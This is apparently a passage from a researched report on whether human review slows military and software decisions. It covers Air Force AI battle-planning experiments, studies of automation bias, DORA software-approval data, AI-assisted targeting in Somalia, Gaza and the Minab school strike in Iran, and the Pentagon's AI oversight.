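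The second experiment, that July, involved matching weapons and aircraft to targets. People took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, the military term for alternative plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters these figures, said some of the software's plans would not have worked. He said it might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

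Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such mistakes are harder to spot than absurd ones. Claude blamed the short deadline, which left developers no time to build in "all the checks and balances". The developers had saved time on building and testing the tool, but its users would have to spend time checking each plan.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is more favourable. It describes the software as being as accurate as people and says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Claude and the department could both be right, since people's plans contain errors too, but neither gave a human error rate.

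Estimates of how much faster the software is also vary. On time alone, it was 120 times faster (eight seconds against 16 minutes). Breaking Defense allowed for the larger number of plans and arrived at about 400 times. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines were 16 times faster. He may have been averaging over several tools.

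None of these figures includes the time needed to check the plans. Suppose 70 per cent of a tool's plans are valid and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. If the officer stops at the first valid plan, checking takes about three minutes on average, and the AI still saves a lot of time. Checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than people needed to write three plans themselves. The officer may also find that all ten share a fault, because a tool that fails to account for cloud in one plan will probably do so in the others.

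Producing more plans increases the time needed to check them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At two minutes per solution, an officer would need about ten hours to check the solutions to one problem.

### Faster and more accurate plans

In the third experiment, in September 2025, AI did better than people on both speed and quality, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. American, British and Canadian personnel typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid.

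Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and pressed them for solutions within an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it.

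The company behind the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

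The comparison also favours AI because it sets typical human performance against the best of several tools. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and the official account does not mention whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. One participant told Henley that some of the AI's suggestions were "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

In May 2026 the Air Force tried three kinds of tool in sequence. The first suggested actions against a target, the second ranked the available means, and the third added whatever support the best options needed. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed up to an hour for one task a week earlier, but could complete five or six in that time with the tool. He was comparing his team with itself after a week of practice. According to Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the participants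 also served as expert evaluators and helped developers improve the tools as they went along. They were therefore not independent judges. The Air Force was still analysing the data when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and he gave no figure for the share of viable plans.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack and can only prepare options for a general. The experiments measure how long the preparation takes, but not how long the general takes to decide. If staff send one general five times as many proposals, the wait for an answer could grow sharply, as it did in the queue model.

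The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, published by Air Combat Command. This time the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario, so an action allowed at the start might later be forbidden. That could be a useful test of whether quick tools keep up with the rules, but the article contains no figures for speed, accuracy or how often plans broke the new rules.

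No account of these experiments describes a live opponent who could see what a team was doing and respond. The experiments are good evidence that AI can shorten one part of a decision cycle, but not that the faster side would have won.

### Army planning tools

The Army has published less. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a brigade's lead plans officer explains a complex defence aloud for 20 minutes, and an AI tool turns the transcript into a draft order within another half an hour. The staff were already in the twelfth hour of their planning cycle, so even an instant draft would not have shortened the earlier planning. No other staff wrote the same order by hand for comparison.

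*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype for much smaller units. A squad leader enters a route and the enemy's expected position, and the software can then practise the attack many times in a simulated village to find a better plan. Corbett wants results within six hours on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000. The software gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, loses 5 if its own squad dies, and gains or loses about half a point for each individual death.

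The published list of rewards contains no penalty for harming civilians. A version that used the same rewards in a real village could follow its instructions perfectly and still quickly recommend an attack that no lawyer would approve. Human review would then be the only protection. Corbett plans to study whether the tool saves leaders time and mental effort but has not yet done so.

### How well people check a machine's advice

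Claude's remedy for faulty plans was to keep a human in the loop, which helps only if the human notices the fault. People sometimes accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. They can also disregard correct output, as the Vincennes crew did.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both too much and too little trust in AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more were better at judging when to trust it.

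In 2025 the researchers gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

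When given advice, the cadets changed their answer 14 per cent of the time and the other group 23 per cent. The paper's breakdown by type of advice gives rates about half as high for both groups, with a similar gap between them. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often if they read that their adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

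A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets may have been better at identifying aircraft, rather than wiser about AI. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the other group only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who can recognise the aircraft have less reason to take advice than people who are guessing. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and public familiarity with AI grew a great deal in between.

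The harder rounds combined shorter time limits with hidden parts of the aircraft, so it is hard to tell how much the time pressure mattered. A medical experiment better isolated the effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates to refer to. In both sessions, they had a time limit for half of the images.

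The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who was initially right followed the AI to a wrong answer. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. Suppose the right answer is 40 per cent, and an expert first says 40 but the AI says 60. An unhurried expert might move halfway towards the AI, to 50, while a hurried one might move to 54, which is a larger error.

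Even under time pressure, the experts gave slightly more weight to their own first estimate than to the AI's. This counts against the strongest version of the argument in The Cipher Brief that reviewers under pressure approve whatever the machine produces. However, the experts had already judged each image independently, and an officer with ten AI plans to review may have no chance to form a judgement first. The study tested only 28 experts on one medical task, so the result may not apply to target selection. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments on other tasks produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation.

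In some situations a person should not intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The pilots monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft. Their trust is reasonable because the Navy has tested the system over many launches under similar conditions, whereas the DASH developers had two weeks.

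Pilots do not always extend that trust to newer tools, and a force gains no speed from tools its pilots refuse to use. In an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone.

### Games and dogfights with an opponent

A few trials have included an opponent who could react. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which players representing the United States, its Asian allies and their rivals could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems. Some players used those settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended, which is close to what Marwala fears in *The Politics of Speed*. But the researchers did not replay the crisis with slower systems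 or compulsory human approval, so the game shows how such an escalation could happen but does not measure how likely it is.

DARPA came closer to testing the value of speed in August 2020, when an AI pilot won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The AI won largely with head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. The result looks like clear evidence that the less constrained side wins, since the human pilot had trained for years under limits that the AI did not have.

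In the simulator, the AI also had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which no real pilot has, and collisions put no lives at risk. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force flew an AI-controlled F-16 against a piloted one. The AI had to follow safety rules, and pilots sat in its cockpit ready to take over, though they did not need to during the dogfights. The flights showed that an AI can fight at close range under supervision. DARPA did not announce who won, and no unsupervised AI flew the same fights for comparison.

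### Approval in software companies

Software developers have measured the effect of approvals for longer than armies have. A team that runs a website may change the site's code several times a day, and each change can break the site. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, asks thousands of software workers every year how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes cause failures and how long repairs take. The first two measure speed, and the failure rate is close to what an army would call reliability.

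*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, summarises the programme's early findings. Teams that needed approval from a manager or a committee outside the team released changes less often and took longer to deliver them and to recover from failures. Their changes did not fail less often. In 2019 DORA reported that organisations with such formal approvals were 2.6 times more likely to be among the poorest performers.

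Suppose a committee meets every Thursday to review changes to a website. A change finished at a random time will wait three and a half days on average. To avoid repeated waits, developers submit ten changes together. The committee then has more to read, and if the site breaks after the release, engineers have ten possible causes to investigate. The weekly review can therefore make failures harder to repair as well as slow the work.

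DORA favours review by a colleague on the same team, along with automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the program. A colleague who works on the same program can usually respond within hours and is more likely than a committee member to understand the change.

The early findings are correlations from surveys, so they are inconclusive. A company may set up a committee because its systems are fragile and often fail, and the committee would then look useless even if it prevented many failures. Berg's mortgage study had a better comparison group and found that a second approval did prevent bad decisions, perhaps because the risk managers specialised in judging weak applications.

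In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption among developers was associated with a 1.5 per cent drop in the rate of delivery and a 7.2 per cent drop in stability. By 2025, when about 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work, greater use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. The tools and people's skill with them had improved by then, but many teams' tests and reviews had apparently not caught up.

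Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, published figures in 2025 that are consistent with the queue model. Among more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily completed 98 per cent more code changes, but the time spent reviewing each change rose 91 per cent. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, and the heavy users may have differed from other teams in ways besides their use of AI.

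Too little checking can also cause delay later. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote several times as much code in the first month, but the increase had largely faded within two months. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by about 30 per cent and the complexity of the code by about 40 per cent, and both increases lasted. The researchers concluded that the poorer code was a major cause of the later slowdown.

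Writing code faster does not necessarily deliver more software to users either. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Leyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the top of that range, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before. Human review may be holding up some of the extra code. But some of that code may be of little value, and removing review would then just release more unwanted software.

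People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly decided whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools did save time, but the comparison was unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI. Captain Sochia's estimate after a week with the Air Force's tools may well be right, but a timed comparison would be much better evidence.

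### What researchers have tested

No published trial appears to have put AI-assisted teams under different oversight rules and then set them against an opponent who could adapt.

| Study | Task | Oversight condition | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH, April 2025 | Suggest actions in a simulated battle | Limits such as rules of engagement, the same throughout | No live opponent described | Decisions seven times faster with AI, about as many errors |
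| DASH, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Not varied | No live opponent described | Ten AI plans in 8 seconds against three human plans in 16 minutes, but some AI plans unworkable |
| DASH, September 2025 | Produce courses of action | Not varied | No live opponent described | Best AI tool 97% valid in under a minute, people 48% in about 19 minutes |
| Three-tool trial, May 2026 | Complete battle-management tasks | Not varied | No live opponent described | One captain reported five or six tasks in the time of one |
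| Kahn and colleagues | Identify aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds | Source of advice and how well tested it was | None | Cadets changed their answers less often than other young people |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimate tumour cells | Expert checks AI, with or without a time limit | None | 7% of cases went from right to wrong, with larger errors under time pressure |
| RAND wargame, 2020 | Manage an Asian crisis | Players chose their systems' autonomy | Human players | Unintended escalation, no slower version for comparison |
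| DARPA dogfights, 2020 | Simulated air combat | AI ignored training rules that shaped the pilot's habits | Human pilot | AI won 5–0 with perfect information |
| DORA surveys | Release software | Outside approval or review within the team | None | Outside approval went with slower delivery and no fewer failures |
| He and colleagues, 2025 | Write open-source software | Not varied | None | Brief gain in output, lasting decline in code quality |
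| Demirer and colleagues, 2026 | Write and release software | Not varied | None | Coding up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% |

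## AI-assisted targeting in combat

Combat involves a live enemy, which the Air Force's planning experiments lacked, but researchers cannot compare the same battle with and without a check. Much of the evidence also comes from anonymous officials or from inquiries that governments have kept secret. The evidence is clearer about where AI is used in targeting and which checks people kept than about how long those checks took.

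### From intelligence record to strike

An army finds some targets on the day, such as a lorry carrying a missile launcher, and selects others, called deliberate targets, in advance. Analysts describe a barracks or a command post in a database, sometimes decades before a war, and planners use those records when the war starts. A mistake in a record can remain for years before planners use it.

The main US software for turning such records into strikes is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, the object-detection programme, and now combines more than 150 data streams for officers to view in one place, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

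| Step | What people do | Where Maven enters |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Analysts describe a site and its use in a database | It draws on the record but cannot correct it |
| Target list | Planners choose sites that serve the operation's aims | It suggests targets and ranks them |
| Plan of attack | Specialists choose weapons and aircraft | It compares munitions, fuel and other needs |
| Review | Imagery specialists and lawyers examine the target | It displays the evidence they use |
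| Approval and launch | A commander decides and a crew fires | It passes information to the commander |

Language models have played a smaller part. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Anthropic's model Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven, and that such models could not yet make targeting decisions. Human reviewers would normally check a deliberate target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images.

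Officially, a person still approves each strike. AI has mainly shortened the work that comes before approval, so planners can send many more targets to the people who approve them.

### Somalia, from December 2017

Maven was used in war earlier than most people realised. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November, dates its arrival in Somalia to December 2017, based on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. US special forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab there from Baledogle airbase. Engineers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country.

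Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This does not establish that Maven caused the increase. The government still classifies which strikes used the algorithms, so outsiders cannot compare strikes made with and without them. They can only compare the periods before and after Maven arrived, and two other things changed at about the same time.

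US strikes in Somalia became much more frequent under President Trump. He ordered 219 in his first four years, while President Obama ordered 48 in eight, according to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. That is about nine times as many a year, so total harm could have grown ninefold with no change in accuracy. Measuring harm per strike would correct for this, but not for the Trump White House's looser rules of engagement, which let crews fire in situations where they would previously have held back.

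A strike on 1 April 2018 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. A US task force watched a pickup truck near the town of El Buur, mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for a man, and killed both. Military investigators found that some of the staff were inexperienced and confused but concluded that they had followed standard procedures, according to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). No public evidence connects Maven with this attack. But it came four months after Maven reached Somalia, so a comparison of strikes before and after Maven's arrival would count it in the Maven period.

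The number of civilian deaths is also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had accepted only two from more than a decade of strikes and raids, while Airwars counted far more. The command's files for the first half of 2019 contained seven reports alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded, and it accepted none of them.

Maven's part in a 2019 attack in Syria is clearer. US forces raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, had pointed most of their surveillance at the buildings. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and took the right arm of a third, who says they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

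If the survivor's account is right, the software worked as intended, because it detected a real vehicle. Nobody found out in time who was in it. The commander had to make a decision he would not have faced without the faster detection, and he apparently had little information to base it on.

### Approval times in Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's army until January 2023, said that its analysts used to identify about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that an AI system called the Gospel produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. Israel attacked about half of those.

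The best-known figures on checking come from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article for the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then let staff treat the list largely as if people had compiled it, and staff spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

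That check would catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but it would miss a man listed because he shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. The officers said the system had listed men for such reasons.

At its peak the list reportedly held 37,000 people. If one in ten names was wrong across the whole list, about 3,700 of these people did not belong to the groups Israel was fighting. Twenty officers working ten-hour days could check every name in about a day if they spent 20 seconds on each, or in about a month if they spent ten minutes. A month is a serious delay in a war, but few of these men were about to fire a missile, and the army could have started with the most important names or assigned more officers.

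The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both descriptions could be partly true, since a rule that requires an independent examination may not specify how long it should take. Six anonymous officers' accounts cannot establish an average for a whole army, and Israel has not published records that would. Gaza's death toll cannot show the effect of the 20-second check, because the army changed its rules on civilian casualties as well as its software. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, from the first day of the war, an order had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

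### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and commanders described this as nearly twice the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. Reviewers worked through the target list before the attack, so they had more than 86 seconds for each target. But negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express.

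In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that much of this work took minutes with Maven.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises, estimated that about 20 people could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps was judging its own performance, and the exercises involved no real enemy.

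The number of targets hit is a poor measure of what AI contributed in Iran. Guided weapons have improved since 2003, so one aircraft can now hit more targets on each flight. A government can also hit more targets on the first day by firing more missiles.

### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds during classes on a Saturday morning.

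The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single site. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

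In 2019 an American analyst recorded that the site had changed, but did so in a tool that was not connected to the main database from which planners drew targets. The database therefore continued to list the school as a Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the football pitch in 2018, unless the images were older than that or nobody examined them closely.

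Before the war, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's naval division was a high priority. Maven processed the Minab record with the others and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Reviewers in the later stages were highly confident in the classification, and nobody removed the site.

Sources disagree about how many people died in the Minab school attack. Bloomberg counts more than 150, including at least 123 children, and Amnesty International counts 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while the United Nations human rights chief referred to 168 victims in all, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. In November, Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* put the total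 at 175. In March, an Iranian-American journalist said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that nobody outside the regime had confirmed its figures. The US government had not confirmed any toll by then either.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a failure that it said "went beyond negligence". The mission, whose findings do not bind any court, found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day were war crimes because they were indiscriminate. The other strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people, Hindustan Times reports.

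The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September officials said that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published the findings, and there was no sign of a release by early December. Nearly everything known about how the mistake happened therefore comes from anonymous accounts.

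### Who or what missed the school

In the earliest detailed explanation, which Semafor published on 18 March, Albergotti quoted former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the error on the thousands of people who maintain US target lists rather than on AI. They said these people had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, because an ordinary internet search could have found the school.

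Bloomberg's account appeared in September and relied on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They agreed that the record was out of date, but described a series of failures rather than one:

- The order for an overwhelming first day left too little time to finalise targets.
- Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
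- Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one.
- Nobody from that team reviewed the school site, partly because officials had chosen not to involve the team in planning.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

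The two accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Semafor describes image-comparison software that would examine a site only after a human reviewer had noticed something odd, while Bloomberg reports that some staff expected the software to notice for them. If both are right, those staff were relying on a check that would not run unless a reviewer first raised a concern. Experiments on automation bias usually test whether people accept a machine's wrong answer. At Minab, people seem to have taken the lack of a warning as approval, even though nobody had set the software to check for the problem.

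CNN reported a more damaging version in July. Its sources said that the targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed review, but senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. According to Straight Arrow News's account of the report, two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If it is correct, the check produced a warning, and people overrode it to save time.

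### Would more time have helped?

The US military had plenty of time. The fence was in place about nine years before the war, and the analyst made the note more than six years before it. Another week of review in February would have changed nothing if reviewers had spent it rereading the same record.

Adding reviewers would not have helped much either if they all used that record. If three reviewers each catch 80 per cent of bad records using separate evidence, together they will miss fewer than one in a hundred. But if they all consult the same database, they may all miss the same bad record, as NATO's reviewers did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

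Extra time could have helped if staff had used it to recheck the records that carried warnings. If 200 of the 1,000 records had warnings, for example, and an analyst needed two hours to compare each with recent images, twenty analysts working ten-hour days would finish in two days. The air force could hit the other 800 targets in the meantime. The real numbers are secret, but such a review would delay only the strikes on doubtful targets.

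The planners had a serious reason for haste, because they wanted to disable Iran's forces before those forces could fire back. A two-day delay would have been far too long for a missile launcher. The case for bombing a building on the first day is weaker, since the building would still be there on the third, although any officers or equipment inside might have gone.

The civilian-harm team might have caught the error, because its work includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings instead of relying on the target's classification. Its reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. Officials told Bloomberg it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. Nobody has reported how long the reviews took, so the time the Pentagon saved by cutting them is unknown.

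One wrong target in 1,000 would be a reliability of 99.9 per cent, but that figure gives equal weight to a school full of children and an empty shed. The Pentagon has also not said how many other strikes went wrong that day. For errors this serious, even a slow check may be worthwhile when they are very rare, provided that it uses different evidence from the original targeting decision.

### What Central Command changed

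Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

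Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst's note again ends up in a separate system, the new software has to find the contradiction from other sources, such as recent images or a school's website.

Nobody has published figures on whether the changes slowed targeting. The automatic part probably takes very little time per target, but a person has to resolve each flag, so the delay depends on how many flags there are and how many analysts are free. A drop in strikes after February would not prove that the changes slowed targeting, since any campaign has fewer new targets to hit after its first days.

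The new checks also have to work the next time commanders are rushed. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had warnings in February and went ahead anyway, which a better warning system would not prevent. A rule that keeps a flagged target off the list until somebody clears it would be harder to ignore, much as an automatic limit at Knight Capital would have stopped the trading that its staff saw but could not stop.

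### Did removing checks speed up fielding?

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum promised a different kind of speed, in delivering new tools to users. It gave each of the seven Pace-Setting Projects until July to hold a first demonstration, so the deadline should be an easy test of whether fewer barriers led to faster results.

Too little is public to say how many projects missed it. GenAI.mil was already running when Hegseth signed the memorandum. Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that Swarm Forge, which tests drones and other autonomous systems with soldiers, scheduled an event in Florida for 22–26 June and chose 25 companies to take part or observe. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the department unveiled Agent Network on 25 June.

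In *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, Edwards (2026) says the system is designed to give commanders options within seconds. It will still undergo testing, operational evaluation and oversight, so its unveiling does not show that it can do so. The department does not appear to have published a list of the projects that met the deadline.

Even a complete list would not isolate the effect of removing checks. A project can miss a date because the technology is hard or funding arrives late, and it can meet one by demonstrating something modest. Nobody has yet made the useful comparison between how long these projects take and how long similar ones took before January.

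The Pentagon decided to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were still moving classified work to other models in September and expected to finish by October. The change may give the department more freedom of action, but its engineers had to spend months replacing tools that already worked.

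The GAO's audit, published on 14 October, examines the Pentagon's oversight of AI. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 64 tasks for using AI responsibly, and 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that the department had completed about 55 per cent of the tasks, against targets of 56 per cent by the end of fiscal 2024 and 76 per cent a year later.

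Officials on four of the ten AI projects in the GAO's survey said their requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, KJZZ reported. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the tools in operations. The principles come from a memorandum and are not binding, so a project could proceed without following them, and ignoring them was unlikely to save much time.

It may even have slowed the department down. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, a gap that began before Hegseth took office. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that closer collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months. The GAO also argued that filling the oversight office's vacancies would help it speed up AI adoption. But auditors tend to favour more oversight, and the GAO did not measure how quickly any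 tool reached its users, so this argument is plausible but unproven.

The department was still reorganising at the end of the year. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by early December the leaders of its Project Agincourt had set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed that autumn. The January memorandum ordered measurements of speed, which would be much better evidence than launch dates. If the AI office has taken them, it has apparently not released them.

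## Cyber defenders, intruders and approval delays

The claim that oversight makes organisations lose contests may be strongest in cyber defence. Unlike the Pentagon, which could choose the day it attacked Iran, people who defend a computer network cannot choose when somebody will break in. They may also need approval from several managers before they change anything, while intruders need no approval from the organisation they attack.

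*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives two reasons why defenders may be slower than intruders. First, defenders have to keep their systems working, so a hospital cannot restart its servers whenever an update appears, while an intruder who fails can usually try again. Second, defenders have more bureaucracy. A security team may need a manager's permission to stop a suspicious program or wipe an infected laptop, and may wait a long time to buy a better tool. Lohn thinks bureaucracy can be the "rate-limiting step", the one that limits the speed of the whole process.

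Lohn collected arguments but did not measure how long decisions took, and he calls his assessments preliminary. He expects criminals and terrorists to face some bureaucracy too, and government hackers in Western democracies to face more. Intruders may also have to work slowly on purpose, because unusually fast activity can give them away.

### Two races

When a software company learns of a flaw, it releases an update, called a patch, to fix it. Defenders try to install the patch before anyone exploits the flaw. If intruders get in anyway, defenders try to cut off the first computer before the intruders reach others.

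Most of the figures on these races come from companies. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises data that Verizon, an American telecoms firm, combines from police forces, security firms and emergency response teams. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents the findings of Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, published its own findings in February. Mandiant and CrowdStrike sell protection, so they benefit from alarming numbers, and the break-ins they investigate may not be typical.

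| Measure, mostly for 2025 | Result | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exploitation of a flaw, relative to its patch | 7 days before | Mean | Kutscher |
| Time to patch a flaw fully | 43 days | Median | Help Net Security |
| Time from entry to spread within a network | 29 minutes | Average | CrowdStrike |
| Fastest spread | 27 seconds | Single case | CrowdStrike |
| Time before one criminal group hands access to another | 22 seconds | Median | Kutscher |
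| Time before anyone detects the intruders | 14 days | Median | Kutscher |

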